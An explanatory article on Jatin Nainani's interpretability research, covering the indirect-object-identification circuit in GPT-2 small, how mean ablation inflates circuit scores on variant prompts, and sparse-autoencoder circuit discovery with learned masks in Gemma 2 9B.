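# Jatin Nainani on scaling and testing circuit discovery in language models

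## Who Jatin Nainani is, and what a circuit is

Jatin Nainani is a researcher in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the internal parts of neural networks produce their outputs. His two best-known results concern circuits, the small parts of a network that carry out a particular task. In a 2024 paper, he and four co-authors tested a famous circuit in the language model GPT-2 small on prompts it had not been built for. Soon afterwards, in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, Caples, Nainani and colleagues (2025) found circuits in a model with nine billion parameters.

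Nainani finished a bachelor's degree in electronics and telecommunication at K. J. Somaiya College of Engineering in Mumbai in 2023, then studied for a master's in computer science at the University of Massachusetts Amherst from August 2023 to May 2025. In October and November 2024 he trained under Neel Nanda, a prominent interpretability researcher, at the Machine Learning Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS) programme in Berkeley. The Gemma work began as a research sprint at MATS. According to his CV, Nainani is now an engineer at the chip maker NVIDIA, where he builds language-model tools that help find the causes of timing problems in chip designs.

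He describes the aim of his research as "turning internal circuits into scientifically meaningful hypotheses". His master's thesis, on protein language models, comes closest to that aim. His few other works are a paper on whether language models plan ahead, another on measuring the creativity of their stories by adding constraints to the prompt, and a smartphone system from his student days in Mumbai that helps blind people find their way by touch.

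### The parts of a language model

A language model reads text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model gives it of coming next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which work in layers. At each token position, a transformer keeps a running vector called the residual stream, which starts as a code for the token and its place in the text. Every layer reads from the stream and adds something to it. The stream after any layer is therefore the sum of the starting code and everything the model's components have added so far (Barez, Wu and colleagues' 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). This lets researchers single out what one component contributed.

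The components that add to the stream are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which work on each position separately, and attention heads, which move information between positions. An attention head computes a query for the current position, and a key and a value for that position and each earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more weight the head gives to the key's position. The head then adds the weighted mix of values to the stream at the current position. Saying that a head "attends" to a word means only that the word gets much of this weight. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 in all.

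A circuit is a small subset of a model's parts that reproduces the model's behaviour on one task when the rest is switched off. The parts in a circuit are called nodes, and the connections between them are called edges.

Attention heads are fairly coarse nodes. Single neurons are finer, but many of them respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. Researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small extra network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of units called latents. They train it to rebuild the original activation from the latents while keeping nearly all of the latents at zero on any given input. Ideally, each latent then stands for one recognisable thing. The rebuilt activations are never perfect, so when researchers run a model on them, they add back the difference from the originals as an error node.

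The interpretability company Goodfire, however, has argued that most neurons have a single nameable role, and that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a model's loss by only 2.9%, according to testingthewaters (2026) in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. If that holds widely, it weakens part of the case for sparse autoencoders.

### Switching parts off and scoring what remains

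The standard test case for circuit work is indirect object identification (IOI). The model gets a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild*. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) also uses the task, partly because the right answer is a single token and there are earlier findings to compare with.

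To test whether a set of heads is enough for the task, researchers ablate the other heads, which means switching them off by replacing their activations. Zero ablation replaces the activations with zeros. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the network depend on the usual, non-zero output of earlier ones. They preferred mean ablation, which uses each head's average activation over a dataset.

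The team averaged over sentences with the same pattern but three unrelated names, none repeated. Every IOI prompt has a name that occurs twice, so an average over IOI prompts would still carry that information, which is half the solution.

The score is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one, here "Mary" minus "John". Faithfulness is the circuit's logit difference divided by the full model's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the full model gives "Mary" a logit of 15 and "John" 11, a difference of 4. If the circuit alone gives a difference of 3, its faithfulness is 3/4 = 0.75. If it gives 6, its faithfulness is 1.5, and it separates the two names more sharply than the model does. That doesn't make it a better description of the model, because the ideal is 1 and values far above 1 are as much a mismatch as values far below.

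A faithfulness score of exactly 1 can also mislead. If a model has two identical parallel routes, each sufficient for the task, a circuit made of only one gets a perfect score but leaves out half of what the model uses. Completeness is the extent to which a circuit contains everything the model uses for the task. To test it, researchers remove the circuit's parts from the full model. If the model still does well, something outside the circuit can do the same job. Wang and colleagues removed the same parts from the isolated circuit and from the full model, then checked whether the two logit differences stayed close whichever parts they removed.

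### The circuit for indirect object identification

According to Wang and colleagues, the circuit finds all the names in the sentence (John, Mary, John), removes the name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. The circuit has 26 attention heads.

Early in the sentence, previous token heads copy information about each token to the position after it. In the example, the stream at "and" then records that "John" came just before. When the model reaches the second "John", two types of head detect the repetition. Duplicate token heads attend directly to the first "John". Induction heads match the current "John" against the record at "and" and attend there. (Induction heads are better known for continuing repeated sequences. If A B occurred earlier, they raise the score of B after the next A.) Both types add a signal to the stream at the second "John" that the name is a repeat, along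 with a pointer to its first position.

The remaining steps happen at the last word, "to". Four S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) put about half of their attention on the second "John" and carry the signal from there to "to". Their output changes the queries of the name mover heads, which then attend less to both occurrences of "John". The signal contains both the identity of the repeated name and the position of its first occurrence, and Wang and colleagues found that position had the larger effect. The three name mover heads instead give "Mary" 0.59 of their attention on average and copy the name into the output.

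The team checked that these heads copy names in general by calculating what each would add to the model's output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The researchers found the circuit by working backward from the output. They replaced one head's contribution along one path with its contribution on a prompt with different names, and looked for a large drop in logit difference. Then they looked for earlier heads that fed into the ones they had found. They also found two heads that make the model less likely to output the correct name. They called these negative name movers and could only guess at an explanation for them.

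Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The circuit's average logit difference was 0.46 lower, giving it a faithfulness of 0.87. That figure covers only attention, because Wang and colleagues left every MLP running. Removing all MLPs after the first layer left the model unable to do the task at all.

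Completeness was harder to establish. When the team removed all three name movers from the model, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They added eight of these heads to the circuit as backup name movers. After that, removing random sets of heads, or all heads of one type, had similar effects on the circuit and the full model. But when they searched for the worst sets to remove, they found some that left the logit differences of the circuit and the full model 3.09 apart, nearly as much as the whole effect they had set out to explain. The circuit therefore describes well how GPT-2 small usually does the task, but it omits some of the components the model can use to do it.

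The three steps should also fail when both names occur twice, because there is no single name left to output. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", after the two names are mentioned and before John hands something over. The full model's logit difference dropped to 1.23, and the model scored the wrong name higher in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. Adding a sentence about John instead did not have this effect. The circuit had therefore helped them find a real weakness in the model. But the model still scored the right name higher in more than three quarters of the prompts with the extra sentence about Mary, which the three steps do not explain. The team left this unexplained, and Nainani studied prompts of this kind two years later.

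### A first paper on automated circuit discovery

Tracing a circuit head by head is slow. In 2023 Arthur Conmy, one of Wang's co-authors, and others published a method that automates the search. In his first interpretability paper, from January 2024, Nainani asked whether the search gets easier if training makes the network tidier. The question fit the interests he had listed at the start of his master's, which included interpretable networks and analogies from neuroscience.

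The tidying method came from *Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023). Their brain-inspired modular training gives each neuron a position in space and adds a penalty to the training loss for every connection, equal to its strength times its length. It also occasionally swaps two neurons in the same layer if that shortens the wiring. Neurons that work together end up close to each other, and most other connections weaken to almost zero. Liu and colleagues had tried it only on small problems and did not know whether it would work on large ones.

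In *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani (2024) trained small networks without attention heads to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. He used five training regimes: no constraint, a penalty on connection strength (an L1 penalty), the L1 penalty with connection length counted in, the L1 penalty with swaps, and full brain-inspired modular training. He then looked in each network for a circuit that detects circles and another that detects straight lines.

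For circles he paired digits such as 3 and 8, which differ mainly in whether the loops close. He ran the network on a 3, copied in the activation of one neuron from a run on an 8, and measured how close the output came to the output for the 8. The neurons that brought it closest, layer by layer, formed the circuit. His main measure was the gap between the outputs of the circuit and the full network, so lower is better. (He calls this gap "logit difference", but it is not the quantity defined above.)

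| Training | Output gap, circles | Output gap, lines | Search time, circles (seconds) | Sparsity of circuit, circles (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full modular training | 1.27 ± 0.18 | 1.33 ± 0.30 | 93.8 | 0.986 |
| L1 penalty with length | 1.80 ± 0.29 | 1.47 ± 0.32 | 94.3 | 0.982 |
| L1 penalty with swaps | 1.95 ± 0.28 | 1.69 ± 0.38 | 94.8 | 0.963 |
| L1 penalty only | 2.34 ± 0.49 | 1.38 ± 0.27 | 94.3 | 0.955 |
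| No constraint | 8.94 ± 1.98 | 7.12 ± 1.59 | 95.4 | 0.864 |

Nainani concluded that modular training significantly improves both the quality and the efficiency of circuit discovery. The results support the claim about quality better than the one about efficiency. The full method beats every alternative for circles, but for lines it is indistinguishable from the plain L1 penalty, and that penalty alone accounts for most of the improvement over the unconstrained network on both tasks. The search got about 2% faster, but the swaps raised the memory needed for training by almost half.

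Nainani acknowledged that his work covered only one dataset and one simple type of network. He also saw a risk that squeezing a network into fewer connections might force each neuron to handle several unrelated features, which would make the resulting circuits harder to read. The broader idea has lasted, and Barez and colleagues devote part of their survey to "interpretability-by-design", including networks trained so that most of their weights are zero. Nainani's next circuit paper studied GPT-2 small, a network that others had already trained.

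## Testing a known circuit on prompts it was not built for

Researchers usually find a circuit with one narrow type of prompt and then score it on more prompts of the same type. But a language model can often do the same task when the prompt is worded differently, and a good score on one wording doesn't show that the circuit explains the others. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested this for the base IOI circuit, the 26 attention heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. If the model still does the task when the wording changes, the same heads may be doing the same jobs or different ones, or other heads may have replaced them.

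### Prompts that should defeat the circuit

The team added more mentions of Mary to the usual prompt, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The DoubleIO variant adds "Mary was happy" after the opening clause, and TripleIO adds "Mary sat on a bench" after that. The right answer is still "Mary", because John still gives the drink.

The circuit's supposed method of removing repeated names leaves nothing to output in DoubleIO, where both names occur twice. In TripleIO, John occurs twice and Mary three times. Nainani and colleagues take the method to mean removing the most repeated name, which would leave "John", the wrong answer. (Their text gives the reason as John being the most frequent name in the prompt. That is a slip, since the most frequent name is Mary.)

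Wang and colleagues ran only the full model on similar prompts, and noticed that the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". Nainani's team generated 200 prompts of each type from templates. They ran the full model on these prompts, then ran the base circuit alone by mean-ablating the heads and paths outside it.

| Prompt type | Faithfulness | Logit difference, base IOI circuit | Logit difference, full model |
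|---|---|---|---|
| Base IOI | 0.895 | 3.119 | 3.484 |
| DoubleIO | 1.285 | 2.722 | 2.118 |
| TripleIO | 2.586 | 3.174 | 1.227 |

The full GPT-2 small model does worse with each extra mention of Mary, though its DoubleIO average still corresponds to odds of about 8 to 1 for "Mary" over "John". The circuit barely gets worse, and on TripleIO it scores slightly higher than on ordinary prompts. Its gap between the two names on TripleIO is more than two and a half times the full model's. The circuit's behavior therefore matches neither the method researchers had ascribed to it nor the model it is supposed to describe.

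The team then compared each head's attention on ordinary prompts with its attention on the variants. Within the circuit, most heads' attention changed by less than 0.05. Only head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6, both counted from zero), an S-inhibition head, shifted clearly on both variants. In the full model, several heads shifted much more, especially the name movers. The circuit therefore processed the variants almost as it did ordinary prompts.

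### How ablation gives the circuit the answer

The explanation lies in the way researchers run a circuit on its own. Wang and colleagues defined theirs by position in the sentence as well as by head. The duplicate token heads, for example, belong to the circuit only at the second "John", because no other name repeats in an ordinary IOI prompt. At every other position, the test replaces the output of those same heads with an average. On a DoubleIO prompt, this has the following effect:

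1. In the full model, the duplicate token and induction heads detect a repeat at the second "Mary" and another at the second "John".
2. Mean ablation replaces their output at the second "Mary", which erases the signal that "Mary" is a repeat.
3. The signal at the second "John" survives. It is now the only repeat signal that the S-inhibition heads can carry to the last word.
4. The name mover heads therefore attend less to "John" and copy "Mary".

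The ablation in effect turns the prompt back into an ordinary one with a single repeated name. This works only because the researchers have marked in advance which name is the subject, which reveals the answer. Nainani and colleagues call the effect S2 Hacking, after S2, their label for the second occurrence of the subject. They stress that it is a by-product of the test and plays no part in how GPT-2 small does the task.

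To trace the effect through the circuit, they divided each head's attention to the token that helps the right answer by its attention to the token that hurts it. For an S-inhibition head, this ratio is attention to the second "John" divided by attention to the second "Mary". The ratios in the full model and the circuit first diverge at duplicate token head 3.0, where the ratio is about 1 in the model but much higher in the circuit. The same happens in induction heads 5.5 and 5.9, and then in head 8.6, where the ratio is about 1 in the model and more than 2 in the circuit.

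Other heads may explain how GPT-2 small gets most DoubleIO prompts right without this help. S-inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 attend mostly to the second "John" even in the full model. Induction head 5.8, however, works against the right answer because it favours the second "Mary" in both the model and the circuit.

Attention measurements like these show where the circuit differs from the model, but not whether the change in attention raises the score. The team had to put the missing paths back to test that.

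### Building circuits for the new prompts

They restored the ablated paths from one token at a time and measured the logit difference. For DoubleIO, restoring the paths from the second "Mary" brought the circuit closest to the full model. The circuit's logit difference fell from 2.722 to 1.621, which is good evidence that the missing paths had caused the inflated score. Restoring the paths from the first "Mary" changed little, and restoring those from other tokens made the match worse.

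The restored paths consist of ten edges, two for each of the three duplicate token heads and the two previous token heads. For TripleIO, the team added the same ten edges for the second "Mary" and ten more for the third.

| Circuit | Heads | Edges | Share of edges also in the base circuit | Circuit's logit difference on its own prompts | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base IOI | 26 | 110 | 100% | 3.119 | 0.895 |
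| DoubleIO | 26 | 120 | 91.7% | 1.621 | 0.765 |
| TripleIO | 26 | 130 | 84.6% | 0.974 | 0.794 |

(The paper gives the TripleIO faithfulness as 0.778 in one place and 0.79 in another. Dividing 0.974 by 1.227 gives 0.794.)

For TripleIO, the new circuit matches the model's logit difference much better than the base circuit did, falling 0.25 below it rather than 1.95 above. For DoubleIO, the improvement is small, from 0.60 above to 0.50 below. Both new circuits' logit differences are more than a fifth below the model's, about twice the base circuit's shortfall on ordinary prompts. The components these circuits leave out must, on balance, help GPT-2 small choose "Mary".

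When both names produce a repeat signal, something else must favor the right one. The team found that both the full model and the DoubleIO circuit do better when Mary comes before John in the opening clause. They traced this to head 2.2, a previous token head that mostly attends to whichever name comes first, and proposed that the choice between the names happens there.

The evidence for that is thin. Nainani and colleagues report no experiment that switches off head 2.2 to see whether name order stops mattering, and an appendix to the paper describes the head as favouring John regardless of order. The direction of the effect is also puzzling. In the base circuit, previous token heads help mark a name as a repeat, which leads the name movers to avoid it. A head that favours Mary when she comes first should therefore hurt the right answer, yet the model does better with that order. They leave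 the details to future work.

### How much of the circuit carries over

The paper's abstract concludes that the IOI circuit "generalizes surprisingly well" and reuses all of its components. The unchanged circuit's high scores can't support this, because they come from S2 Hacking. The 100% overlap in heads can't support it either, because the team started from the base circuit and only added to it, which guaranteed that figure. For the same reason, the overlap in edges is just 110 divided by 120 or 130.

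Better support comes from path patching, which Wang's team had used to find the original circuit. Nainani's team applied it to every head in GPT-2 small, so it could have revealed heads outside the base circuit. None had a large enough direct effect on the output to count as a new name mover. The same S-inhibition heads as before had the largest effect on the name movers' queries. The heads that feed into them were also the same, and on DoubleIO prompts, patching them at the second "Mary" had the opposite effect.

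This is evidence that the main heads keep their functions, but it doesn't show that all 26 do. Eight of them are backup name movers, which Wang and colleagues found only after removing the regular name movers, and the paper doesn't describe doing this on the variants. It also doesn't test whether the new circuits are complete, and their shortfall suggests that they aren't.

A weaker version of the claim holds up well. The added edges all begin at repeated mentions of Mary, which ordinary prompts don't contain. A single circuit in which every repeated name feeds the duplicate token heads would therefore cover all three prompt types. On this reading, the original circuit had the right main parts, but the description of where in the sentence they work was too narrow.

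Another way to test reuse is to find a circuit separately for each format and then compare the circuits. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) did this in 13 models, using arithmetic problems written in digits or in words. Each circuit was the 1% of MLP units with the highest estimated effect on the answer.

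| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the circuit for digits (1 = identical) |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

Models with more overlap between their digit and English circuits also did better in English (a correlation of 0.75). Within a format, models were usually more likely to solve a problem if it strongly engaged the digit circuit. De Varda and colleagues cite Nainani's paper as earlier evidence that one circuit can support different behaviours. Their own results link reuse to generalization but don't show whether the shared units carry out the same computation in each format.

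### Same parts, different mechanism

Counting the parts that circuits share can mislead in both directions. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found circuits that look different but do the same thing. The models had to continue a repeated sequence. After A B C D and some other words, the prompt repeats A B C, and the model should output D. The researchers built prompts from rarer or more common words and ran an automated circuit search on five models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

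In the largest model, circuits for different word frequencies shared 37% of their combined edges on average. Circuits from two searches on words of the same frequency shared only 39%, so most of the difference was noise from the search. The team then took the edges that the search had chosen for only one frequency and added them to the core that all the circuits shared. These edges raised accuracy on other frequencies by 81% to 97% as much as on the frequency they were chosen for.

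To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small models to answer by either copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised table, depending on a cue. In the six models where ablation confirmed two separate routes, the edges specific to one route did not help when the model had to use the other.

They found another way that an evaluation can overstate how well a circuit works. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of every part in a circuit, including those the search rejected. In the largest model, doing this raised the shared core's accuracy by 85 percentage points. Their conclusions don't transfer directly to DoubleIO, however, because their search kept or dropped each connection at all token positions together, while the DoubleIO circuit differs from the base circuit only in the positions it uses.

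The opposite case, where the same head works from different information, occurs in the IOI circuit itself. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for each ordinary IOI prompt that the model got right. The method needs one run of the model and no ablation, so S2 Hacking can't arise. Wherever a head's attention to a token is important, the method looks for a small set of earlier contributions without which the head would not attend there.

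They then grouped the circuits by similarity. GPT-2 small's circuits split cleanly into two groups by name order, and wording hardly mattered. Wording mattered more in Pythia-160M, a model of similar size. Name mover head 9.9 appears in both groups but receives very different signals. When the right name comes second, four heads mark it with a signal that a language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". When it comes first, head 9.9 relies on more general cues about sentence structure. These descriptions are only suggestive, as Franco and colleagues acknowledge, because a language model both wrote and graded them.

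Name order therefore matters even on ordinary prompts, which have no second "Mary". This also makes shared heads weaker evidence of a shared mechanism. The DoubleIO prompts come in both name orders, and a list of 26 heads can't show whether those heads use the same information in each order.

### Whether circuits make the model's mistakes

On DoubleIO and TripleIO, the base circuit fails as an explanation because it does better than the model. It also differs from the model on the prompts it was built for. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (July 2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked for ordinary IOI prompts on which the circuit and GPT-2 small disagree most. They paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 others that supplied the replacement activations. For each of the million pairs, they measured the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the model's, which is zero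 when the predicted probabilities are identical. The average was 5.15 and the worst case 14.64. Many of the worst cases involved a kiss or a necklace, and the researchers suspected that parts of the model outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic.

In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) examined the model's errors. GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name above the right one on 884 of 100,000 ordinary IOI prompts. Under mean ablation, the base circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. On the rest of the model's errors, the circuit gave the right answer. Three circuits found by automated search reproduced between 11.4% and 41.7% of the errors, even though the searches were designed to match the model's full output, including its mistakes.

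The team then searched for parts missing from the base circuit that would help it reproduce the model's errors. They added 63 combinations of head and token position and tested the expanded circuit on 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong. The share of errors reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on the model's correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of the same kind reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors, so the errors depend on particular parts.

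Some of those parts carry information about the object John is giving. Replacing this information with that for "snack" corrected 107 of the 137 errors that the larger circuit newly reproduced, which fits the earlier finding about kisses and necklaces. Other parts are early heads at the position of the correct name, whose output can make the name movers less likely to copy that name. As with S2 Hacking, the base circuit gets these prompts right because ablation has removed information that misleads the full model.

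Average scores hide this kind of mismatch because the model makes few errors on ordinary prompts. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the base circuit scored 0.956 on a version of faithfulness while missing most of the errors. The model's errors should be far more common on DoubleIO and TripleIO, so those prompts would be well suited to the same test. Nainani and colleagues report averages over 200 prompts, so it is unknown whether their new circuits fail on the same prompts as GPT-2 small.

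## Finding circuits in a nine-billion-parameter model

The IOI circuit comes from GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, few enough for researchers to test one at a time. Gemma 2 9B, which Google released in 2024, has more than 70 times as many parameters and can do tasks that small models can't, but it is much harder to search. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports 425,984 latents even in the smaller Gemma 2 2B, with one SAE per layer.

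In January 2025, Caples and colleagues posted an interim report on a method that finds circuits in Gemma 2 9B and aims to keep them small enough for a person to read. They attached only a few SAEs to the model, chose latents with a learned binary mask (a set of on/off switches trained together), and left out the error nodes.

### Where to put the sparse autoencoders

The method adapts *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), in which Sam Marks and colleagues built some of the first circuits out of SAE latents. Marks's team put three SAEs at every layer, on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers, so it would need 126 SAEs, and a model with 80 layers would need 240. The SAEs usually have more parameters in total than the model.

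Caples and colleagues used four SAEs, all on the residual stream and about ten layers apart. Later layers get all their information from the stream, so if a set of latents at one of these points keeps the task working, it must include everything the rest of the model needs for it. An SAE on an attention or MLP output doesn't guarantee this, because information can go around it through the stream.

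Cost didn't force this choice for Gemma 2 9B. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, had already released SAEs for all of its layers, including the attention and MLP outputs. The saving matters for models that have no such set. Google has since shown that full coverage is practical at three times the size: McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, trained SAEs for every layer of Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. (Callum McDougall is also a co-author of the Gemma 9B post.)

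In the comments, one reader pointed out that a circuit built with a single SAE on the last layer could reproduce the model's behaviour almost perfectly and still give next to no insight into how the model got there. The authors agreed that, because of the gaps between SAEs, their circuits can miss how and when the model computes something. They argued that the latents are still useful as readable checkpoints, because researchers can describe the layers between two SAEs by what goes in and what comes out. They also accepted the reader's point that they hadn't compared four SAEs with a denser set. As a remedy, they proposed training SAEs on the change in the stream over ten layers instead of on the whole stream.

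The circuits also have no measured edges. When Marks asked where the edges in the post's diagram came from, the authors replied that those edges only show the direction in which attention moves information.

### How to choose the latents

The direct way to find out whether a latent matters is to replace its activation and measure how much the score changes. This change is the latent's indirect effect. Measuring it separately for every latent takes too long, so researchers estimate it. Attribution patching uses a single gradient:

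estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∇ₐL(m(a))

Here, a is the latent's normal activation, a′ is its replacement, m is the model and L is the score. The formula multiplies the change in activation by the slope of the score at the starting point, so it gives zero wherever that slope is zero.

Suppose the score rises one for one with a latent's activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat. If the activation is 3 and ablation sets it to 0, the score falls by 1. But the slope at 3 is zero, so attribution patching estimates an effect of zero.

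Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the slope along the straight line from a to a′:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∫₀¹ ∇ₐL(m(a + t(a′ − a))) dt

In the example, the slope is 0 for the first two thirds of the way and 1 for the last third, so it averages 1/3. The estimate is −3 × 1/3 = −1, which is correct.

Marks's team ranked latents this way and kept those above a threshold. Caples and colleagues objected that this scores each latent on its own while the rest of the model runs normally, but in the finished circuit, most of the model is off. For example, a latent in the first SAE might affect the answer only through ten latents in the next, each carrying a tenth of the effect. A threshold could keep the first latent and drop the other ten, leaving it with no way to influence the output.

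The team therefore trained all the switches together. Ordinary training can't adjust a switch that is strictly on or off, so they used continuous sparsification, which lets each switch take values in between and gradually pushes it fully on or off. They trained the circuit to match the full model's logit difference with as few switches on as possible. The sparsity multiplier sets how much keeping the circuit small counts in training, and raising it gives smaller circuits. Because the target is a match, training also penalizes circuits that score far above the model, as the base IOI circuit did on TripleIO.

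Earlier circuit research had used learned masks. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* treated the search as an optimisation problem over edges, partly because gradient-based scores ignore which other edges are present. The reader who had objected to the skipped layers complained that the post didn't cite this work, and said the post's real novelty was the narrower step of applying masks to SAE latents. The authors thanked the reader for the reference and didn't dispute the point.

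Marks asked why masks should perform better. He thought the technique was the same as subnetwork probing, which Conmy's team had found to do about as well as its own automated search. Attribution patching had later seemed to do slightly better than the automated search. The authors answered that those studies scored circuits by their overlap with one found by hand, whereas their own work measured faithfulness and completeness. They added that the switch to SAE latents quite possibly explained most of the difference. The first point is sound, but they had not tested the second.

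Another commenter, Matt Levinson, doubted that masks handle cooperation between latents well. He compared the training to lasso regression, a statistical method that penalises every variable it uses. Lasso tends to keep only one member of a strongly interacting group, and it can miss a group whose members matter only in combination. His objection challenges the researchers' explanation for their results, that masks select latents that work together. The researchers had demonstrated this advantage only in a toy model.

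### Leaving out the error nodes

The reconstruction losses from many SAEs add up until the model barely works, so Marks's team added error nodes. These can be essential to a circuit. In *What is the functional role of SAE errors?*, removing the residual stream's error nodes from a subject-verb agreement circuit in Gemma 2 2B destroyed the model's performance.

Caples and colleagues objected that error nodes distort the comparison between circuits. An error node counts as one node however much information it holds, and nobody can interpret that information. A worse SAE leaves more of the activation in the error node, so the circuit needs fewer latents to reach a given faithfulness. An SAE that reconstructed nothing would leave the entire activation in the error node, and the resulting circuit would be perfectly faithful while containing no latents and explaining nothing.

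Nainani later came close to this case himself. In *Mechanistic evidence that motif-gated domain recognition drives contact prediction*, Nainani, Reimer and colleagues again used error nodes and ranked latents by indirect effect. For one of their two proteins, the error node at one layer scored 0.59 without any latents, close to the threshold of about 0.6 for a sufficient circuit. They left that layer out of their analysis.

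Less error accumulates with only four SAEs, and the Gemma team recovered much of the model's performance without error nodes. Their faithfulness scores therefore include the error the SAEs introduce, which makes high scores harder to reach. For the same reason, readers can't directly compare the sizes of these circuits with those of circuits that have error nodes.

### Averages and templates

The team used mean ablation, with a separate average for each token position. This requires prompts built from a template, so that each position always has the same role. Each position also had its own mask.

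When a reader asked about zero ablation, the authors explained that setting latents to their average values preserves whatever all the prompts have in common. For example, a latent that marks the text as Python is active in every code prompt, so its average keeps it on and the circuit doesn't need to include it. With zero ablation, the circuit would have to include every such latent.

The circuits are therefore small partly because they cover only what varies within one template. Position-specific averages also produced S2 Hacking when Nainani's team ran the base IOI circuit on new prompts, so a high score on one template is weak evidence of how a Gemma circuit would perform on another.

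The authors acknowledged that many of the more interesting tasks don't fit a template. For those, they would need zero ablation and a single mask for all positions. They suggested training a classifier to sort tokens into roles and using a separate mask for each role.

Nainani's next language-model project, *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025), gives an idea of how large circuits can get without templates. The team studied Gemma 2 2B on programming problems, using zero ablation and adding latents in order of indirect effect until the circuit recovered at least 60% of the model's original prediction. Each circuit contained between 20,000 and 30,000 latents, counting a latent once for every position where it appears. The project also used SAEs at every layer and no learned masks, so the lack of templates accounts for only part of the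 difference in size.

Another reader found a bug in the code that calculates the averages. The code updates a running average after each prompt, but it divides by the batch number instead of the number of prompts so far. With the 40 batches of 16 prompts in the code the reader quoted, the last batch supplies a third of the average when it should supply a fortieth. In the reader's simulation, the bug made the replacement values noisier but not consistently too high or too low. The reader wasn't sure how much this affected the results, and the thread contains no reply from the authors.

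### How masks compared with integrated gradients

The team tried both methods on four tasks. In the two Python tasks, the model has to predict what the interpreter will print, including the error message that begins with "Traceback". The team chose these two because only models with more than two billion parameters can do them. Even a model with 70 million parameters can do subject-verb agreement, the main task in *Sparse Feature Circuits*.

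| Task | Example | Right answer | Learned masks compared with integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary keys | Looking up "Maria" in a dictionary of ages that doesn't include her | Traceback | Far more faithful; integrated gradients stayed below 50% |
| List indices | Asking for item 8 of a list with six items | Traceback | More faithful for any given number of latents |
| Subject-verb agreement | "The carpenters that the dancers praise" | are | More faithful with fewer latents, but by a smaller margin |
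| IOI | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" | Mary | More faithful with fewer latents, though the circuit needed many |

IOI was a deliberate stress test. Wang and colleagues' circuit in GPT-2 small consists of 26 attention heads, whereas the Gemma method examines only the residual stream. For "Mary" to reach the output, each of the four SAEs needs a latent that carries the name, even if the layers in between do nothing with it. Different prompts use different names, so the circuit includes many latents for individual names, while the 26 heads work for any name. A circuit's size therefore depends heavily on the units researchers choose.

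The post's best-known figure is for a circuit that reaches 95% faithfulness with fewer than 20 latents, but Caples and colleagues don't name its task in the text. The task is probably list indices or subject-verb agreement, because dictionary keys needed the most latents and IOI also needed many. The figure therefore probably doesn't describe the dictionary-key circuit, which they analysed in detail and used for their most striking result, a prompt that fools Gemma.

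The faithfulness test also favours masks, because they are trained to make the circuit's logit difference match the model's, which is almost exactly what faithfulness measures. Integrated gradients instead estimates what happens when one latent changes in an otherwise intact model, without optimising for that match.

### Whether Gemma uses the same latents

A mask trained only to match a score might select latents that can produce the right answer but that the model doesn't normally use. The team ran two completeness tests to check for this.

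In the first, they took a circuit of 55 latents for subject-verb agreement and drew five random sets of 14 from it. They removed each set from both the circuit and the full model, then compared the two logit differences. Many of the results were close to each other. Removing all 55 latents from the full model reduced its logit difference to zero.

The second result is stronger because it shows that the model can't do this task without those latents. Testing five random sets is a weak check for missing parts, since the large mismatches in GPT-2 small appeared only when Wang and colleagues searched for the worst sets.

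For the second test, the team removed whole circuits of different sizes from the full model and measured how much of its performance remained. On subject-verb agreement and dictionary keys, both methods found circuits whose removal eliminated almost all of the model's performance. Integrated gradients sometimes did slightly better, which fits how it scores each latent, by estimating the effect of removing it from the full model. Each method therefore did best on the test that most resembles how it selects latents.

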